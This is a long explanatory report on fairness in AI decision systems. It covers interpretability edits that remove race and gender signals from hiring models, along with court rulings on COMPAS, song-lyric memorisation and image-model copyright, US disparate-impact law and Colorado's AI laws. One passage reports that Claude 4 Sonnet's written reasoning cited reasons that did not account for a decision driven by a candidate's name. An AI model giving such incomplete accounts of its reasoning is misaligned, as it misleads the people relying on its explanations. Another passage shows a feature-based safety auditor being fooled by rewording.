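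A model can represent a fact without using it, so a direction that separates two groups may not affect any decision. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene on it. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports such a test on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using fictional university applicants whose names suggested their race. Nguyen and Tan searched for a set of directions along which copying the model's values from one applicant's run into another's gave the same answer as changing the name in the text. At the best layer, the answers matched for up to 85 percent of new pairs, so the model was evidently inferring race from names and using it.

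Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's position along these directions with the average over all applicants. Before this change, Gemma admitted 62 percent of applicants with white names and 50 percent of those with black names. Afterwards it admitted 58 and 63 percent, a smaller gap in the opposite direction. Their measure of how much decisions on identical profiles varied with race fell by more than half. Telling the model not to discriminate had increased the same measure by 45 percent.

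An older method lets a person choose what to remove. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and others, 2024) applied it to a classifier that identified people's professions from their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of "features", few of which are active at once. People can often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. The researchers traced which features affected the classifier's answers and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. They removed one that responded to female-related words in women's biographies but kept one that responded to "nurse" and "RN", which they judged relevant to the task.

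A successor method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) identified professions about as accurately as the 2024 method. On biographies in which profession and gender were unrelated, the classifier's output predicted a person's gender with close to chance accuracy.

### Hiring decisions before and after the edit

Karvonen and Marks asked language models whether to interview candidates for jobs in information technology. They submitted each of 111 real résumés with names and pronouns that suggested different races and genders. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a long statement of principles.

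With simple prompts, the models the researchers could edit showed gaps in interview rates of no more than about two percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were leading models in mid-2025, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any of the realistic settings was 12 points.

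Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page caused the gap, but the gap remained about as large after they deleted it. The gap disappeared when they asked the models for a short explanation before the answer, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

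The edit requires access to a model's activations, so they could apply it only to four models with public weights. It reduced the gaps in the realistic settings to less than 2.5 points in every case and less than one point in most. The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU score | Interview rate, simple prompt | Interview rate, realistic prompt |
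|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the change for Gemma-3 12B. Even if race and gender each made a difference of 12 points, and the edit raised everyone to the rate of the most favoured group, the average would rise by only 12 points. It rose by 13.5, and the real gaps were probably smaller than 12 points. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient towards everybody.

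### Routes and stated reasons

Swapping names is enough to show that race or gender influenced a decision, but finding out how can be harder. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks used résumés without names and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically black colleges.

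This result may mean that the models inferred the candidates' race, or that they responded to something else about the colleges, such as prestige or academic focus. Changing the résumé is a poor way to separate these explanations, because no two real colleges differ only in the race of their students. The researchers therefore applied the race edit, which they had built from unrelated scenarios, and the gap mostly disappeared. They present this as their strongest evidence that race was involved, but accept that they cannot rule out other influences. If the race direction also carries some information about prestige, the edit would have removed that too.

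The study also tested whether the reasons models gave for their decisions were the ones that mattered. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out its reasoning in one setting, it recommended interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often for black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name and pronouns, and the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. One résumé got an interview under the name Tamika Williams but was rejected under the name Todd Baker. The reasoning for the rejection cited the résumé's outdated format and mostly military and government background, but the reasoning for the interview had listed the same concerns.

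Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which would justify the action. They argue that explanations produced after the fact are presented as motivating reasons but are at most normative ones. An outdated format might be a good reason to reject a candidate, but it can't explain why Todd and Tamika were treated differently. It may still have contributed to the rejection, because a stronger résumé might have earned both of them an interview. The comparison therefore shows that the stated reasons were incomplete, which refutes an employer who claims that they fully explain the decision.

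### Whether outputs are enough

Karvonen and Marks found both the gaps and the incomplete reasons by comparing outputs. This fits an objection by the philosopher Maya Krishnan. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other end, such as preventing discrimination, and that there are other ways to achieve that end. According to Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), she thinks that outcome data are enough to identify bias and that developers can correct it without being able to explain the model.

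*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that one can't work out what an algorithm will do by reading its code, but one can examine its training data. One can also test how a decision would have changed if a particular fact about the applicant had been different, an experiment nobody can run on a human manager.

Krishnan is right about outcome criteria, but a table of outcomes cannot show whether a model meets a process criterion. Swapping a name in the input and rerunning the model does test the process, without looking inside the model. The case for studying activations therefore depends on situations where no simple change to the input can test the process.

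The college experiment is one such situation. A long résumé can also suggest a person's race through clubs, neighbourhoods and past employers, and an investigator who deleted every clue might have little left to assess. Changing the model's representation of race can cover clues that nobody thought to list and prompts that nobody thought to test. An employer who had relied on the simple prompts would have approved a model that later favoured one race by 11 points. The edit worked in every setting that the researchers tried, though they still had to compare outputs to know that.

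Other philosophers reply to Krishnan that people are owed explanations even when the outcomes are good. Buijsman lists several of their reasons, including people's ability to advocate for themselves and the legitimacy of those who hold power over them. A circuit could help only so much with such explanations, because, as Pedeferri (2021) puts it in a summary of Krishnan's paper, describing the causes inside a network does not justify its output, just as an account of someone's neurons would not tell us whether they had good reasons for an answer. That seems right, but a candidate who was denied an interview because of his name would still want to know the cause, precisely because nothing justified it.

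### What the methods still miss

For now, researchers rarely have a complete and reliable account of why a language model gave an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November, lists incompleteness, scale and robustness among the field's open problems. It also warns that partial or mistaken explanations can create false confidence.

An edit may stop working when the text changes. Nguyen and Tan described the same kind of applicants in a bulleted list instead of a sentence and applied the edit they had learned from the sentences. Gemma's admission rate fell from 41 percent to less than 4. Karvonen and Marks got much better results across prompts, but they used larger models and a different method, and it is unclear which made the difference.

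A further weakness of methods that depend on sparse autoencoders is that the list of features depends on the autoencoder. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) examines the same kind of profession classifier with a more specialised autoencoder and finds a much larger circuit, with additional features for gendered names and pronouns. A person can't switch off a feature that the autoencoder never separated out. The diagrams also contained error terms, parts of the activations that affected the answer but that no feature captured.

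*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested how stable the features are when the wording changes. In its example, the most active features for a request about growing a pathogen concerned pathogens, but after a small change of wording they concerned workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second. In the worst cases found, replacing one word with a synonym changed roughly nine of the 20 most active features in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and two or three in Gemma 2 2B. Part of this instability comes from the models themselves, since the same kind of change altered the predicted next word 21 percent of the time. A new training method brought the autoencoder's output much closer to the real activations but did little to stabilise the features.

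The edit that Karvonen and Marks used changes the model's own activations and needs no autoencoder, so it avoids these problems. But it is open to Lin and Liu's (2026) objection, in *Position*, that researchers often treat a successful intervention as proof of a mechanism without stating what else would have to be true. They cite an experiment in which changing activations along either the expected direction or an unrelated one altered the model's behaviour as predicted. They reviewed ten papers in detail and had two people assess 30 from their titles and abstracts. None had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. In the college experiment, the crucial assumption is that the race direction encodes nothing else that affects hiring. Researchers could test this by editing a direction for prestige and comparing the results.

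More research could remove all of these limits. Outsiders also lack access to the weights of the leading commercial models because of company policy. Neither more research nor access to the weights would settle which influences a fair model should be free of.

### Which features count as proxies

The person who removes features from a profession classifier has to decide which ones are about gender. Correlations in the training data don't help with this, because every nurse in the data was a woman and the feature for "RN" therefore predicted gender just as well as the feature for female-related words. The researchers kept the "RN" feature because the task was to identify professions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the method as a way to remove features that respond to "irrelevant stimuli", and which stimuli are irrelevant depends on what the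 classifier is for.

That choice was easy because everybody agrees that nursing words are good evidence that someone is a nurse. It would be harder for a model that predicts who will succeed as a manager. A feature for career breaks might carry information about commitment, childcare, or both. Tracing the circuit would show how strongly the feature affected the prediction and how closely it correlated with gender, but two people could interpret those numbers differently.

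Friedler (2023), in slides on auditing, gives a test for when a model cannot use a protected attribute indirectly. If nobody can predict the attribute from the remaining inputs, then information about it can't influence the model's output. An auditor can train a classifier to guess race from everything else in the data, and if the classifier fails, there are no proxies to worry about. It seldom fails on real data, because postcodes, schools and job histories all carry some information about race. If it succeeds, a model could use race indirectly, and an experiment on the model's activations can then show whether it does.

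Even then, people can disagree about whether to call the result discrimination. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (2019) says that if surname and ZIP code contribute most to a prediction, "we can assert that this model has discrimination towards certain race". Someone might object that a ZIP code can also affect an insurance claim through flooding or traffic. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2020) leaves open how much bias an algorithm has to encode before its outputs count as discriminatory. Measuring that a proxy moves interview rates by half a point doesn't settle whether that is too much.

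### Information that a model may need

Removing a representation of race or gender can also remove something useful. UTICalc, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to test a young child for a urinary tract infection, originally used both race and a variable that separated circumcised boys from girls and uncircumcised boys. Few people would want a model to ignore the second variable, because anatomy affects the risk of infection. Using race is more controversial, because a statistical link between race and illness may reflect how people live or what care they receive.

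The model's internals cannot show which explanation of a racial difference is correct. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) makes this point about models that predict whether patients will return to hospital. A racial difference in readmissions may reflect unmet need for care, so a person interpreting the model has to know about the affordability of healthcare as well as the weight of each input. People have to settle why readmissions differ before they can say whether erasing race would make the predictions fairer or merely worse.

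Sometimes a model has to use race to correct for other people's bias. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues imagine teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. An algorithm that is given students' race can learn that these students do better at college than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions for them. If a researcher fixed the race direction at its midpoint, the algorithm could no longer make this correction, and the teachers' bias would lower its predictions for these students. Whether someone accepts that result depends on whether they want race to have no influence at all or want equally able students to have equal chances.

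*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) tests whether language models distinguish between groups when they should. Each of its benchmarks has 1,000 questions in which the correct answer depends on group membership and 1,000 in which it does not. Some questions concern forms of discrimination that American law permits. The first of two scores measures how often a model recognises a difference that matters, and the second measures how often a difference it draws is correct. A model that had lost all information about race and gender could hardly do well on the first score.

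The answer key determines what these scores mean, most clearly on the benchmarks about how groups *ought* to be treated, one of which concerns affirmative action. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) looks for sets of neurons that seem to encode the relevant fairness principles, then tests them by switching them off. Success would show which principle a model applies, but would not give anyone a reason to adopt it. Karvonen and Marks treated any preference for black candidates as bias, and one of their prompts explicitly prohibited discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups. A supporter of affirmative action could accept all their measurements and still want to keep part of the gap they removed.

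### Counterfactual fairness as the target

*Counterfactual fairness* requires that a prediction about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. Swapping names on a résumé is a simple test of it. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, a paper from November, turn the idea into a four-stage procedure:

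- Create a second version of each person's record in which their race is different.
- Switch off each layer in turn to find the one that contributes most to the difference between the two predictions.
- Measure how much of the effect of race passes through that layer.
- Shift the layer's activations against the direction that separates the two versions whenever the model makes a prediction.

They applied this to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that makes predictions from tables. They used two datasets, the Broward County records and the data behind UTICalc.

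The first stage requires deciding what else would have been different if race had been. In one version, the researchers changed race and nothing else. In the other, they asked a language model to also change whatever race would plausibly have affected. These versions match the two readings of a black defendant's question about how he would have fared as a white man.

Suppose the defendant has five prior arrests but would have had three if he were white, because of how police treat white people. The first version compares him with a white man who has five arrests. The second compares him with a white man who has three, and a model that is fair in this sense must give both men the same score. Someone who holds a defendant responsible for his record will prefer the first comparison, while someone who blames the police for the extra arrests will prefer the second. A language model's guess about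 how many arrests he would have had if he were white cannot settle which comparison is right. The researchers also discarded 23 percent of the language model's Broward records because they conflicted with causal patterns estimated from the data.

The choice also affected the results. When the researchers learned the shift from UTICalc records in which only race had changed, the average effect of race on UTICalc predictions fell by 15 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Accuracy may have fallen because race carried medical information or because the shift damaged something else. The researchers suspect that records with only race changed were partly unrealistic. When they learned the shift from the language model's versions of the Broward records, the effect of race on the Broward predictions fell by 4.6 points and accuracy barely changed. But a strong shift learned by changing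 only race in the Broward records increased the effect of race on those predictions by 16.5 points.

The procedure also reveals less than it appears to about how race affects the model's output. The layer that contributed most accounted for only 1.6 percent of the effect of race. Anderson and colleagues report that most of the improvement came from the "direct" effect of race, rather than effects through correlated features. But their formulas separate influence that passes through one layer from influence that bypasses it, and race's influence through a correlated feature, such as a person's arrest record, could take either path.

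Anderson and colleagues chose counterfactual fairness partly because it concerns individuals and causes. It also suits interpretability tools, since researchers can change a model's representation of race and see whether the prediction changes, while testing error-rate balance requires data on what people went on to do. But being easier to study isn't evidence that it is the right criterion. They say that their procedure does not certify a model as fair, because the definition of fairness is still under debate.

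### One circuit and two verdicts

A hypothetical case shows what people could still dispute if the technical problems were solved. An employer's model screens 100 résumés twice, once with Georgetown as the candidate's college and once with Howard. It recommends 50 interviews for the Georgetown versions and 42 for the Howard versions. Researchers trace the whole circuit and find two sources for the gap of eight. When they hold the model's representation of race constant, the numbers become 48 and 45. The remaining gap of three comes from a feature that tracks how many of a college's graduates already work at the company. When they hold that constant too, the model recommends 47 interviews for each.

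Two managers accept all of this. They also agree that employees from colleges with many graduates at the company tend to stay longer, and that the company has few people from Howard because its recruiters never went there. The first manager wants to fix the representation of race and keep the other feature. She thinks the model will then no longer discriminate, because it will treat white and black Howard graduates the same. The second thinks it still will, because it will count the small number of Howard graduates at the company against Howard's students, most of whom are black, when the company caused that shortage by not recruiting there.

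The first manager judges the model by whether it uses race, and the second by whether it perpetuates an earlier exclusion, which is close to Hellman's worry about compounding injustice. Both have read the circuit correctly, and tracing it in finer detail would not change either one's mind. The researchers could remove the second feature as easily as the first, so the employer has to decide whether to have it removed.

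## Court rulings and government rules: who sets the criterion

The employer who has to choose between the two managers does not have the final say, because a rejected applicant can sue. A court then has to decide the case, even if philosophers still disagree about what fairness requires. The usefulness of evidence about the model depends on the standard the court applies, and under some standards the model's workings don't matter.

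### A secret score at sentencing

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

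Loomis made three arguments that using the scores had violated his right to due process. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

| Loomis's argument | The court's answer | What the full formula would have added |
|---|---|---|
| He could not check the accuracy of a secret formula | He could check the 21 answers listed in the report and argue against the scores | How much each answer counted, but not how well the scores predict reoffending in Wisconsin |
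| A score based on groups denied him an individual sentence | A judge may consider group data along with other factors | Nothing, since Northpointe's own guide says that the scores predict group behaviour |
| The score took his gender into account | Using gender makes the scores more accurate | How the software used gender |

On the first argument, Loomis relied on earlier cases in which judges had sentenced defendants using reports the defendants could not see. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin thought his case was different because he and the judge had received the same report. However, neither of them knew how Northpointe had weighted the answers. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that the sentencing court did not know which state's population the software had compared Loomis with.

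Loomis could check the listed answers, such as 12 previous arrests, for errors. But like Glenn Rodríguez, he would have needed the formula to show that an error had changed his score.

In the argument about gender, Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS worked. Loomis said that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that it assessed men and women in the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. The court did not decide who was right. It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both.

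This reasoning fits Loomis's description of the software better than the state's. Suppose a man and a woman give identical answers and get the same raw score, which is higher than the scores of 65 percent of men and 85 percent of women. Ranked against their own sex, he gets a 7 and she gets a 9, even though men with those answers probably reoffend more often than women with them. If men's raw scores are generally higher, separate rankings tend to lower men's final scores and make a 7 mean different things for men and women. Inspecting the software would have shown whether its use of gender served accuracy, but it would not have resolved Loomis's objection to any use of gender, accurate or not.

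The court allowed judges to go on using COMPAS, within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as decisive on whether a person can safely live under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores has to warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
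- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The software compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need regular updating.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

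The court did not choose a criterion in its warning about race. It cited ProPublica's error rates, noted that Northpointe disputed them, and said it could not assess the research. Its warning that a tool may classify more minority offenders as high risk matches neither side's criterion, because this can happen whether or not the tool's error rates or predictive values are equal across groups. A judge who reads the warning learns that there is a controversy, but not whether to discount a score or by how much.

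Disclosing the formula would probably not have changed Loomis's sentence. The sentencing judge had originally named the risk assessment among the reasons for refusing probation, but later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. The formula could not show whether the score made a difference, because that depends on how the judge reasoned. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

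### Whether a model contains the works it learned from

Loomis's case depended only partly on facts about the software. Whether a trained model contains copies of the works in its training data sounds like a much more technical question. Courts in Munich and London ruled on it a week apart in November 2025 and reached opposite results.

The Munich case concerned song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. It noted that the models gave the memorised tokens very high probabilities, "often close to 100%", as quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics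 memorised by ChatGPT*.

Probabilities like these are strong evidence because they multiply. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 99 percent will produce the whole passage word for word about 61 percent of the time. At 50 percent per token, it would do so less than once in a quadrillion attempts. A line can also have a high probability for other reasons, such as being part of a repeated chorus, so the best evidence comes from lines that appear for the first time.

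The court then ruled that the memorised text inside the model and the text shown to users were both reproductions in law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). OpenAI relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining. The court accepted the exception for assembling training data but not for training the model itself. It ordered OpenAI to stop, provide information and pay damages. GEMA lost a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by wrongly attributing altered lyrics.

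In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose model Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text. Getty gave up its main copyright claims because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Access to the weights would not have supplied that evidence, because weights don't show where training took place. The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK. Getty's theory, as Adde (2026) summarises it in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, was that making the model would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK.

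The judge rejected this. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights come from patterns learned during training. Getty had limited success on trade marks, because some generated images had displayed its watermark. The distinction between storing works and learning patterns can be fine, since a model may learn to redraw a watermark that appeared on many photographs without being able to redraw any one of the photographs.

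Applying each test to both sets of facts separates the effect of the facts from the effect of the law. The last column shows the test Getty wants.

| Facts about the model | Munich: has the model memorised the work? | London: does the model contain a copy? | Getty: would making the model in the UK have infringed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts bring out the work nearly word for word | Yes, so there is a reproduction | Unclear | Depends on how the developer trained it |
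| No prompt brings out the work | No evidence of a reproduction in the model | No, so the model is not an infringing copy | Depends on how the developer trained it |

The different facts in the second row are enough to explain the different results. If GEMA had been unable to get any lyrics out of ChatGPT, its claim about memorisation would have failed in Munich too. The first row is harder to resolve because neither model keeps lyrics or photographs as separate files, so someone has to decide whether weights store a work if they can regenerate it. The Munich court decided that they do. The London judge described weights as the product of learned patterns, but she might or might not have said the same about a model that reproduces whole songs.

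Better knowledge of the model could therefore have mattered under either court's test. Recovering particular Getty photographs from Stable Diffusion would have contradicted the London judge's main finding. Evidence that ChatGPT had looked up the lyrics during the conversation, instead of producing them from its weights, would have weakened GEMA's case that the models contained them, but not its claim about what users saw.

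Neither ruling is final. OpenAI announced an appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Härting, in *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, finds it surprising that the Munich court did not refer the case to the European Court of Justice. Hogan Lovells also lists an appeal in Getty's case as pending. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 and argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy, according to Tobitt (2025), *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*. If the Court of Appeal agrees, memorisation will no longer decide such cases in Britain, and a developer could lose even after proving that its model stores no copies.

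### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The court hearing the London appeal will choose between two readings of one phrase. American discrimination law has two separate standards, which correspond closely to process and outcome criteria.

*Disparate treatment*, a process criterion, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but excludes one group much more than another without adequate justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma or test results for its better jobs. The requirements kept out many more black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work. Congress wrote the disparate impact standard into employment law in 1991.

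A disparate-impact case starts with outcomes. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. If a screening model recommends 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of black applicants, the ratio is 70 percent, which anyone can calculate from the counts without seeing the model. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the applicants can win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

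Disparate impact is therefore only partly an outcome criterion, and interpretability can help with the later steps. An employer who doesn't know why its model rejects people will struggle to show that the reasons relate to the job. The applicants need an alternative, and a search like Singh and Castillo's might find an equally accurate hiring model with a smaller gap.

The two managers who disagreed about graduates of Howard and Georgetown can each find support in this law. The first wanted the model to stop using race. Disparate treatment covers that concern, and the experiments that detect race inside a model provide evidence on it. The second objected to counting how many of a college's graduates already worked at the company. Under disparate impact, she could ask the company to justify that feature even if it is unrelated to the model's representation of race.

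The standards can also conflict. An employer who notices a gap could close it by giving black applicants a lower cutoff, but that would treat people differently because of race. Critics of disparate impact think the threat of lawsuits pushes employers to do this quietly. Defenders reply that employers seldom record a racist motive, that a model has no motive to record, and that a pointless requirement keeps people out whatever its author intended. Research could test the part of the critics' claim that concerns how employers behave, but people who agreed on the findings could still disagree about whether an unequal result is enough to require an explanation from the employer.

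### The federal turn against disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in court under the 1991 law, but they have less reason to expect a federal agency to take up their case.

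A second order that December, Executive Order 14365, concerned state AI laws and singled out Colorado. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain how that ban could override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026).

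### Colorado's two laws

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which required developers of "high-risk" systems, and businesses using them, to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Businesses using the systems also had to run risk management programmes and assess the systems' impact, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. The law did not name a statistical measure, so developers could not tell from it whether to equalise selection rates, error rates or predictive values.

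The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April, and the federal government moved to join the suit two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways. It made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, which the government said would require them to discriminate, and it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. Whether someone accepts the second argument depends on whether they think the law may favour a group to make up for past exclusion or must ignore race, not on any fact about a model.

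The law changed before the court considered these arguments. The Justice Department, Colorado's attorney general and xAI jointly asked for a pause, and a magistrate judge agreed that the state would not enforce the law until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he may have been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

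The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, mainly gives people information and a chance to respond. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. A business must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the tool played. The person can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be able to learn the main factors behind the output, but nobody has to disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

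These rights would help a person in Rodríguez's position, because he could have the wrong answer corrected and the decision reviewed without reconstructing the formula. But the law does not cover sentencing or parole decisions. It also does not require scores or predictions themselves to be corrected, so someone who accepts the data but thinks the score is unfair can get a human review, but the law gives the reviewer no standard to apply.

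Whether the law applies can depend on how people use a tool's output. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome or meaningfully alter how the decision is made. An employer might say that the manager would have rejected the applicant anyway, much as the sentencing judge said about Loomis. The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 include a presumption about when a tool has had a material influence, and the US Chamber of Commerce wants it narrowed. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) also asks for at least twelve months to comply, because the attorney general has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

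The suit against the old law was still going on in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), although the replacement law may have left the court little to decide. Whether a state may constitutionally require AI companies to prevent disparate impact remains an open question.

### Whether fairness rules make models produce false results

The Justice Department also claimed that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". In some cases, one can check this claim by examining a model.

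Suppose a lender's model estimates a 20 percent chance of default for applicants in one group and 10 percent for those in another, and both estimates match the actual default rates. If a law required equal average scores, the lender might have to report 15 percent for everyone. That figure would be wrong for both groups, so the federal claim would be correct.

But the lender could keep the true scores and lend to everyone below 25 percent instead of 15 percent. It would then approve both groups at the same rate but lose more money to defaults. Calling the results false does not settle whether a law should require the lender to accept that loss, which is a question about the criterion.

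Changing a model's outputs can make them more accurate. If old records overstate the first group's risk, and its true default rate is 12 percent, lowering its score from 20 to 12 removes an error. Other outputs have no obvious outcome to check them against, because they aren't predictions that later turn out true or false. For example, Karvonen and Marks edited hiring models so that a candidate's name made little difference, and this changed some of the models' recommendations about whom to interview.

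Colorado's first law never took effect, so nobody can point to a model that it distorted. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* adds that the law did not expressly require companies to build bias into models, although the executive order alleged that it did. Supporters of the federal position could answer that a vague duty backed by penalties may have the same effect, since a cautious developer will remove any gap between groups that might attract a lawsuit, including gaps that reflect real differences. Researchers could test this plausible prediction by comparing models from before and after such a law took effect.

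The FTC based its version of the argument on deception. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on 1 July, holds that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output against their reasonable expectations, even to comply with state law. The company might avoid this by truthfully disclosing the model's aims. The FTC gave Colorado's revised law as an example. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that the agency argued from the effects of a ban on algorithmic discrimination. That argument fits the old law much better than the revised one, which no longer includes the duty to prevent such discrimination.

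Opponents deny that obeying a consumer protection law can deceive consumers. EPIC (2026) urged the commission to withdraw the statement and argued that it has no authority to override state laws. The two sides also seem to have different people in mind. An employer who buys a screening tool may expect the most accurate ranking and feel deceived by anything else. The applicants, who did not buy the tool, may expect it to ignore their race. Examining the model could show how far its output departs from its most accurate prediction, but not whose expectations count. The statement is guidance and not a binding rule, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes, so the courts would decide whether it overrides state laws.

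### When a rule makes the evidence decisive

Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination, and the federal government turned against disparate impact, though nobody had learned anything new about how hiring or lending models work. A legal standard can bind everyone in a jurisdiction and still be wrong, and a later legislature or court can replace it. While it is in force, though, people who disagree about fairness have a shared test to argue under, and facts that had changed nobody's mind can start to decide cases.

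If Florida had required in 2016 that risk scores have positive predictive values within five percentage points of each other for black and white defendants, Northpointe would have won in court, because the values in ProPublica's file are 63 and 59 percent. Barenstein later found the mistake in the follow-up period, and correcting it changes the values to 55 and 49 percent, so COMPAS would have failed. The correction hardly affected the real argument between ProPublica and Northpointe, but it would have reversed the verdict under the imagined law. ProPublica could have welcomed that result and still thought that Florida had chosen the wrong measure.

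## Political bias and deception in language models

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Unlike the imagined Florida law, the order specifies neither a measure of neutrality nor a margin. OpenAI, Anthropic and a team led from Berkeley have each proposed a test, and the same answer can pass one and fail another. Developers also test whether their models deceive people, and disputes about deception depend much more on what happens inside the model.

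### Four definitions of neutrality

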